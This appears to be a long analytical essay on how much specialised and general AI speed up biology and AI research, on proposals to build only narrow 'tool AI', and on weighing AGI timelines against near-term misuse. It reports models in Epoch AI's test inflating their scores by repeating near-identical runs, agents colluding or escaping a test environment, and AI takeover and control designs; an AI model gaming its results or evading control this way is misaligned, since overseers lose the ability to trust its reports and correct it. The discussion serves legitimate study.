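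A model's knowledge of biology, as measured by ordinary tests, is a poor predictor of how well it will operate a biological tool. *Same Biology, Different Scores* compared versions of the same tests with and without a requirement to run code. Some models that did well without code scored close to the minimum when they had to use it, and the ranking of models could change. On questions that depended mostly on reasoning, access to code sometimes made the results worse.

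The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and tools together, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Seven agents and the 1,131 tools counted for the Global Risk Index make 7,917 pairs. If each agent could use any two of the tools, there would be almost 4.5 million combinations, and new agents and tools would appear before anyone had finished testing them. Evaluators could start by pairing the seven agents with the 13 tools rated Red, which would require only 91 tests. They might miss dangerous combinations of tools that seem harmless separately, but this would still be far better than testing no combinations.

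The argument is about what could happen, and the brief reports no case in which a combination proved much more dangerous than its parts. RAND's test is closer to direct evidence, and it found that the agents were promising but unreliable.

In biology, most of the new capability comes from the specialised tools. Without the protein programs, the Virtual Lab's agents could have discussed nanobodies but would have had no good way to predict which ones might work. An expert could still have used the programs without the agents. The general system accounts for most of the wider access to these capabilities, since it replaces some of the knowledge and programming skill that the programs require.

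### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing costs

Specialised software has helped to build AI for years, as Drexler observed of programs that designed parts of neural networks. The best measurements of how much it helps come from AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It searches for better algorithms in four steps:

1. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it.
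2. Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, proposes changes to the program.
3. The test scores each new version.
4. The system keeps promising versions and gives them back to Gemini as a starting point for more changes.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also found a 23% faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

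AlphaEvolve made the calculation 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, because the calculation was a small part of the training. A 23% speedup cuts the calculation's time by about 19%, so it must have taken up roughly 5% of the training time. Even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5%. Savings like these are valuable to a company that spends billions on computing, and they can accumulate, but doubling the pace of progress would take a great many of them.

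AlphaEvolve is only partly specialised. Its search procedure handles only problems whose answers a computer can score, but a general-purpose model supplies the ideas. Google DeepMind's own experiments suggest that both parts matter, since results got worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary search or used only a smaller language model.

A comparison with AlphaTensor, an earlier and narrower Google DeepMind system, shows what the general part of AlphaEvolve added. AlphaTensor searched only for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks depend. For four-by-four matrices, it improved on a method from 1969 only in arithmetic that uses just zeros and ones. AlphaEvolve did better, finding a method for complex numbers that needs 48 multiplications instead of the 1969 method's 49. Unlike AlphaTensor, it could also work on data centres.

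### The dispute over chip layout

Google's work on chip layout is a purer case of narrow AI, but its value is disputed. Chip designers have to decide where each block of circuitry should go. In a 2021 paper in Nature, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a specialised model could do this in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used the method for several generations of the chips it trains AI on.

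Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result and reported in 2023 that commercial software and an older search method generally did better than Google's model. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the test was unfair because the critics had not first trained the model on other chips, which was central to the method, and had given it much less computing power. Nature added a warning to the Google paper in 2023 and removed it a year later, after publishing further information from the researchers.

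Google's continued use of the chip-layout method suggests that it works well enough for Google, but doesn't show that it beats the best alternative, which it would have to do to provide uplift. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's private designs. Even if the model were clearly better, its effect on AI progress would be uncertain, because layout is one stage in making a chip, and a somewhat better chip is one of many things that go into a better AI model.

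### Faster progress at Anthropic

General-purpose models now seem to be speeding up AI research by much more than a few per cent. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined internal data on test scores, computing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

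That estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's own index of model ability gave a figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

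METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2, so without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. If the true pace is only 1.4, AI's 80% share would be about 0.3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

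Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic likewise attributed the large improvement in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to its human researchers, saying they had made the advances without significant help from AI (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*).

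METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a smaller experiment, tested more directly how much better models help. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task and didn't compare either model with working without AI. But the task was similar to the work AlphaEvolve does, and people did it much faster with the better general-purpose model.

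Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

A model can speed up research without being able to do it alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent something as useful as a recent human discovery, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers had published the technique too recently for two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to have seen it. Epoch AI gave each of these two 3,000 hours of GPU time, cut off their internet access, and asked for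 a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human technique, on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the extra time. The method also appeared to copy earlier work. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' reports made these results look better than they were. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from chance variation, although their recorded reasoning included the point that this would inflate their scores. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and someone who sees only that run will think the method works. A company that used such a model would have to pay people to check everything it reported,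 which would offset some of the time saved.

Two newer models had probably learned about the human technique in training, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the published result, so implementing the idea was also difficult. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

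METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent programming and running experiments and 40 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the first part five times as fast and doesn't help with the second, the project takes 12 + 40 = 52 days. Research then moves about 1.9 times as fast, although AI has contributed no ideas. METR measured model scores, not the length of projects, so this example doesn't explain its estimate exactly, but it shows how progress could double before AI can invent much.

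Even if the first part took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so research would be only 2.5 times as fast as before. A larger speedup would require AI to help with the ideas. The newsletter Normal Tech reports that agents doing open-ended AI research still lack creativity and judgement, and that other obstacles may appear once they improve, such as a shortage of computing power or the need to collect data from real experiments. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

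In AI research, the general model contributes more than the specialised tools. The measured contributions of specialised systems are savings of around 1% and a disputed improvement in chip layout, and the system that produced the savings relied on a general-purpose model to generate ideas. The most useful specialised component in these cases may be the automatic test. AlphaEvolve could improve Google's software because a computer could score every attempt. Epoch AI's models also had scores, but they could raise them by chance without improving the method.

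## The proposal to build only narrow AI

Specialised programs already supply much of what AI offers biology, and some researchers conclude that people could have most of AI's benefits without building AGI. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued this at a conference in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and recommended "tool AI" instead.

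Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. Anthony Aguirre, also of the institute, worked out a detailed version of the proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre defines tool AI as AI that people can use and control, as opposed to AI that rivals or replaces them. He would also allow general-purpose models of roughly human ability if people stayed in control of them, so "only narrow AI" is a convenient name for the proposal but a little too strict.

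### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre expects the worst dangers from systems that combine three properties:

- Autonomy means carrying out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight.
- Generality means handling a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained the system for, and learning new ones.
- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

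AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, was strong only in generality. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these, but that a system with all three properties could replace people entirely and might be impossible to control. The rules he proposes become stricter as the properties accumulate:

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
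|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Developer registers with a national authority | Evidence that the risk of major harm is acceptably low, plus independent audits |
| All three | Authority approves a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Any system above the computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

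The computing limits would start at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations a second while the system runs. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. A developer could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe.

Aguirre wrote this in March 2025, hoping to stop such systems before anyone built them. He already counted OpenAI's o3, a model from around that time, as strong in intelligence. The best general-purpose agents of late 2026 are more capable than o3 and can work for long periods without supervision, so by these definitions they are probably strong in all three. Governments that adopted the proposal now would have to restrict products that people already use, and Aguirre warned that withdrawing a system after release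 is very hard.

Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on one of these properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

### Why narrow systems should be easier to control

A chess program can surprise its makers with a brilliant move, but it will only play chess. Aguirre describes this as unpredictable results within a predictable scope. A general-purpose model's scope is unpredictable too. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it picked up many abilities they hadn't planned or foreseen. Testers can check a chess program thoroughly because they know what it is for, but they can't write a test for an ability nobody has thought of.

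A narrow system also lacks the knowledge needed to escape. A Go program models only the board. It has no information about computers, electricity or the people who might switch it off, so it can't plan to stop them, however well it plays.

This works less well for tasks that require broad knowledge of the world. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive safely enough, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Without that knowledge, the car would be easier to contain but more likely to crash. He mentions a compromise in which developers use half of a fixed amount of computing power for general training and half for a few specialised skills. The resulting system might be very useful, but it would again have abilities that testers hadn't anticipated.

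Aguirre accepts that the proposal would delay cures for diseases, but argues that people can always build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a mistake. That is a good argument if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or who has a disease that AGI might cure in time.

### A general system without goals

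Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, also wants an alternative to autonomous AGI, but one that keeps broad knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. Keeping a system narrow limits its intelligence. Bengio and colleagues would rather remove its goals and restrict its actions, so that it could still know about every subject.

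Scientist AI, the proposed design, has two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A doctor might ask how likely a drug is to lower blood pressure, and the system would reply with a probability. Its training would reward only accuracy, giving it no incentive to favour a particular answer.

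Such a system could also check what agents want to do, and block any action whose probability of harm is too high. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well. Under one, an action has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and under the other it has none. The system would average them:

probability of harm = (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0%) = 5%

If the limit were 1%, the checker would block the action, while a system that simply picked the harmless theory would allow it. Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. This is a problem for anyone who wants only narrow AI, because a narrow checker could supervise a self-driving car but probably not a general-purpose agent.

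The design was still mostly a research plan in 2025, and researchers had tried the main methods only on small, specialised problems. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next and having other software carry out each answer. They would use another copy of the system to refuse such questions, but say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

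They think narrow agents might be safe if their abilities and permitted actions were limited enough, but warn that such agents could collude. Suppose one agent finds weaknesses in software, another writes convincing emails and a third moves money. Together they might be able to rob a company, even if none of them could do it alone. A plan this elaborate seems to require at least one agent with a broad understanding of the situation. Simpler collusion, such as keeping prices high, requires much less understanding.

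More capable agents have already shown some of this behaviour. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), Tegmark described a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said agents found one another in chats and cooperated, but also suspected one another of cheating and came into conflict. His account doesn't show that narrow agents would do the same.

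### Misuse of permitted tools

Keeping AI narrow would do little about the harms that narrow AI already causes. Voice-cloning software and most biological models are neither general nor autonomous, so they would face few requirements under Aguirre's rules.

Aguirre accepts that tool AI can be dangerous. He compares it to a chainsaw, which can kill someone but won't decide to, and compares AGI to a pet tiger. He would place an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, and would restrict the public release of powerful models because users can remove the safeguards. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he concludes that tools about as powerful as those of early 2025 are "probably manageable" if governments make the effort.

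This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the additional rules, rather than narrowness, protect against misuse. Those rules would have to identify dangerous abilities one field at a time, which regulators would need to do whether or not anyone banned AGI.

### Specialists that act like one agent

A company could also connect permitted tools until they behaved like the systems the proposal is meant to prevent. In the shop example, separate services for pricing, advertising and stock come to act together like a ruthless owner.

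Aguirre sees combining specialised systems mainly as an advantage. If the parts exchange messages that people can read, people can follow what the system is doing and step in. No single part would be close to AGI, although the whole might be highly general and capable. He cites Drexler's AI services as one model.

A system's autonomy depends largely on whether a person remains in charge. The same software has little autonomy if the shopkeeper approves every price, advertisement and order, and much more if the shopkeeper goes home and leaves it running. If a combined system were already general and intelligent, leaving it to run unsupervised would add the third property, autonomy, and a regulator who examined only the software would see no difference.

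The experiments with orchestrators and teams of agents suggest that truly narrow systems would be hard to combine into a general one, since the breadth in those experiments came from general-purpose models. But Aguirre's version of tool AI permits general-purpose models of about human ability, so a company could legally obtain the parts it needed.

### Competition between tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of tool AI, used Google Maps as an example in an essay from the early 2010s. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would also do the driving. Karnofsky argued that programmers can almost always separate the calculation from the action, so even a very intelligent AI could work like Google Maps.

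Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools for two reasons. One is speed. Suppose a program takes one minute to plan a trade and a person takes nine minutes to check it. Making the program ten times as fast cuts the total only from 10 minutes to 9.1, but then removing the person cuts it to six seconds. As AI improves, companies therefore have more to gain from removing the person, who may also be adding mistakes. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, they at first improved on the computer's choices, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games by overruling it or clicking on the wrong move.

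Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also do everything a tool does by not acting when action wouldn't help, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer to this. A system that only estimates probabilities can still work out which experiment would be most informative, and a scientist can then run it. This keeps some of the benefit of choosing data, but the scientist still takes time to run the experiment.

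The commercial argument against building only narrow AI has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that AI companies build agents because customers want them, and the best agents now do whole days of skilled work. To change this incentive, Aguirre proposes strict liability for autonomous general systems, which would make them expensive to sell. Tools would be exempt. This could work within one country, as safety rules do for aircraft and medicines, but companies elsewhere might still build agents.

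Tegmark replies that other countries have no reason to want AGI either. In *The Hopium Wars*, he criticises the strategy of building powerful AI quickly so that democracies stay ahead of China, and argues that only the machines would win such a race. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that AGI is so uncontrollable "that China won't want it either". His conclusion follows if both governments believe that nobody can control AGI. But a government will still be tempted to build it if it thinks it has found a way to control it, or suspects that its rival has.

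### Defining "narrow" in a rule

Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that its developers designed and trained it for. A regulator can apply this definition to a product on the day of its release, but it is much harder to apply a year later, when a customer has connected the product to a dozen others.

The proposal's definitions partly address this problem by accounting for changes that could make a system more autonomous. A system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it act by itself, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. No similar condition applies to generality, so a developer could claim the exemption for narrow systems even if customers were likely to combine the product with others. A simple improvement would be to judge a system's generality by what it could do after any connection that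 a customer could easily make.

Governments could also limit different things:

| Limit on | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What a model knows and can do | Others can train an open model further, or connect it to a model that knows more |
| Permissions | Which files, accounts and machines a system can use | Whoever runs the system can change them |
| Connections | Which systems can exchange information | People can carry results from one system to another |

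Limits on training stay with the model after release, at least until someone retrains it. But they reduce what the model can do for everyone, including users with good reasons to want broad knowledge.

Permissions are more flexible. A program that reads invoices can have access to one folder and no power to make payments, even if its model contains a lot of information about banking. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni is much less worried about rogue AI than Tegmark is, and the two disagreed over whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment in the summer of 2026 was a case of rogue AI or human error. But *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) reports that they agreed AI systems should get only the access they need. Tight permissions make sense on either view because they limit the damage from both careless operators and rogue systems.

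Limits on connections between chips address the combining of AI systems most directly. Aguirre suggests that manufacturers build AI chips that can communicate only with other chips on an approved list. This could prevent anyone from secretly assembling an enormous cluster. It would do much less to prevent someone from combining small specialised models, which might all run on one chip.

### What the proposals say about combined systems

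Aguirre's method of counting computing power covers combinations of models. For each output, it adds up the computing behind every neural network that contributed, including training. If three general-purpose models each took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, each would be below the limit of 10²⁷, but an output that depended on all three would exceed it.

Combining specialised models would almost never reach the computing limit. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about one 100,000th of the computing that went into GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A company could combine a thousand models of that size and use only 0.02% of the limit, and it would need five million to reach it.

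Many copies of one model could also stay within the total, because the method gives no reason to count the same training twice. The limit on speed would apply instead. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person, so a limit of 10²⁰ would allow between 10,000 and 100,000 copies to work together. Models that reason at length need far more computing, so considerably fewer copies of them could work together.

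The count also stops wherever a person significantly changes what one system passes to the next. This fits the aim of keeping people in charge, but it gives companies a reason to have an employee edit the intermediate results just enough to restart the count. An inspector would have to judge whether the employee was really making decisions.

European rules have a related gap. Their treatment of a modified model also depends on how much computing power the modification took, and connecting two finished models takes hardly any.

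The most practical solution may be to regulate the combined system and make whoever assembles it responsible for testing it. A company that connected a planner, a payment program and an email writer would then have to show that the result was still narrow, or accept the stricter rules. This would work for a product with an owner, but not for a patchwork AGI, because nobody would have assembled it.

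## Weighing near-term misuse against AGI that may be years away

How much effort governments should put into AGI rather than fraud, fake images and DNA screening depends partly on when AGI is likely to arrive, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. A ten-year research programme will finish too late to help if AGI arrives next year, but if it arrives in 2060, officials could concentrate on misuse for several years and lose little.

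### When forecasters expect AGI

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, so a careful forecaster gives several dates with a probability for each, and explains what would count as AGI.

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. One is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

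Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, down from his earlier forecast of three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). He uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists predicted when most of them would agree that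 such a system existed.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Two to three years |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals, at limited cost | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
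| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, 50% chance by 2047 |

Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are approximate because the experts' figures are medians from separate questions.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to beat top experts decades before the panel expects it to beat 90% of professionals. Beating top experts is harder, so the different definitions don't explain the gap. Timing may explain part of it, since the panel answered about six months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues give that estimate as the biggest reason for their new dates.

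Recent experience favours people with shorter timelines. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. The panel's own short-term predictions also tended to be too low. In spring 2026, the median forecasts for the longest programming task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

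But the short forecasts have been unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates hardly changed in August, then jumped again in November. Under the group's August model, the speed-up that the group later inferred from METR's report had a less than 4% chance of happening. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes the opposite shift during 2025, when many experts became sceptical of early dates. Because these forecasts can move by a year or more in three months, they could easily move back.

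### The case for a later date

METR's report is about progress in AI research, and it has no evidence on whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines mostly doubt that it will. An AI company can score a new program in minutes, but learning to run a hospital well might take data that only hospitals can provide, and collecting it could take years.

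Tadepalli also thinks AI deserves less credit for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing used for experiments. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling the usual growth in experimental computing makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If such effects multiply, a twofold speed-up would still leave a factor of about 1.6 for other causes, so this objection weakens METR's conclusion rather than overturning it.

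Employees' estimates are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even 7 times as fast, the company would be better off losing 98% of them than losing its best models, a trade few of them would probably accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest AI instead of going back to an older model, GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. That implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, not counting whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

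AI also does worse on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending the test results suggests that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam considers several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the workplace data would be more useful than a test to a company deciding whether to replace an employee.

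These are good reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2027, but much weaker reasons to expect it in 2050. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it fails either when AGI comes that soon or when it takes longer.

AGI that arrives soon might also take a long time to affect the world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI have come to expect AGI within a few years but think it will transform the physical world slowly. On that view, AGI could arrive soon and still leave decades to prepare for the worst dangers.

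### Reasons to put misuse first

Misuse is happening now, and victims lose money, privacy and sometimes their lives while action is delayed. But its nearness is a reason to deal with it first only if AGI can wait, and if Hassabis is right, AGI is only two or three years away. A death in 2035 matters as much as a death in 2027, although it is harder to predict.

There is also better evidence for misuse than for AGI, at least for some harms. Police forces and charities can count fraud complaints and abusive images. The evidence for catastrophic misuse is nearly as thin as for AGI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A quarter answered 0.005% or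 less, and another quarter answered 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The evidence therefore gives good reason to fund work against fraud and image abuse, but little reason to rank an engineered epidemic above AGI.

People also know more about how to reduce misuse. In a survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic would be 1.25%. With better protection for AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers, their estimate fell to 0.4%, though nobody has measured such a reduction. Governments may also adopt obviously useful measures without extra campaigning, in which case a donor might achieve more by funding work that nobody else will.

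### Reasons to put AGI first

An AGI catastrophe could be far larger than an ordinary case of misuse. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. That would be over 800 million people. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

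| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The column for the rapid scenario is the closer guide to the danger from AGI, because in that scenario AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, whereas in the slow scenario it is only a capable assistant.

Large stakes matter little if the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, and experts disagree about whether it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the estimates of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. No past cases exist to show who is right. Misuse might also kill on the same scale, since a severe enough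 engineered epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people.

Preparing for AGI will probably take years, because researchers have to invent methods of control and governments have to negotiate agreements. But people who prepare early may prepare for the wrong thing. For example, detailed rules written in January 2019 for the separate AI services Drexler envisioned would soon have needed rewriting.

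Some people think very little time remains. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. A short deadline is a reason for urgency, but it also rules out a lot of useful work. A five-year research programme would finish too late if AGI arrives in two years, while if AGI is thirty years away, researchers could start twenty years from now and know much more about it. Starting such a programme immediately helps most if AGI is roughly five to fifteen years away. Anyone who expects AGI in 2027 needs measures that work quickly, such as the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want.

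### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation helps to show which of these disagreements matter most. Over *T* years, if the yearly chance of a serious misuse event is *h*:

misuse risk = [1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ] × loss

AGI risk = (chance that AGI arrives within *T* years) × (chance of catastrophe if it does) × loss

The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one event, assuming *h* stays the same every year and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next.

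The survey by Williams and colleagues gives two illustrative values of *h*. They asked 46 experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

*h* = 0.3%: 1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

*h* = 1.5%: 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

The survey concerned language models, so neither figure measures the risk from narrow models. The 0.3% is a baseline for epidemics that people cause by any means, not the risk that AI adds. Parry and colleagues later asked a similar question and explicitly counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

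A later survey also casts doubt on the 1.5% figure. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Later estimates should therefore have been near 1.5% if the experts had meant their answer literally, but the median in the later survey was again 0.3%. Among those who answered a second time, it fell to 0.2% after they learned that language models had not significantly helped novices in the laboratory trial. The surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people overestimate how much a test result will change their minds.

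To isolate the effect of timelines, first suppose that both kinds of disaster would kill the same number of people, and that AGI, if it arrived, would have a 10% chance of causing one within the ten years.

| Chance that AGI arrives within ten years | AGI risk | Larger risk if misuse is at 3% | Larger risk if misuse is at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Misuse | Misuse |
| 20% | 2% | Misuse | Misuse |
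| 30% | 3% | About equal | Misuse |
| 60% | 6% | AGI | Misuse |
| 90% | 9% | AGI | Misuse |

With the lower misuse rate, AGI is the larger risk if its chance of arriving is above about 30%. The panel's forecasts imply a chance somewhat below 20% by the end of 2036, while Lifland and colleagues would give a much higher one, so the two groups would disagree about which risk is larger. With the higher misuse rate, misuse is the larger risk even if AGI is certain to arrive.

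But the assumption of equal deaths is unrealistic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI gave enough science graduates the skills for an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The catastrophe in the panel's survey would kill at least 800 million people, about 570 times as many.

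That difference matters more than when AGI arrives. Even if AGI had only a 2% chance of arriving within ten years, it would cause an expected 0.02 × 0.10 × 800 million, or 1.6 million, deaths. Misuse at the higher rate would cause 0.14 × 1.4 million, or about 200,000.

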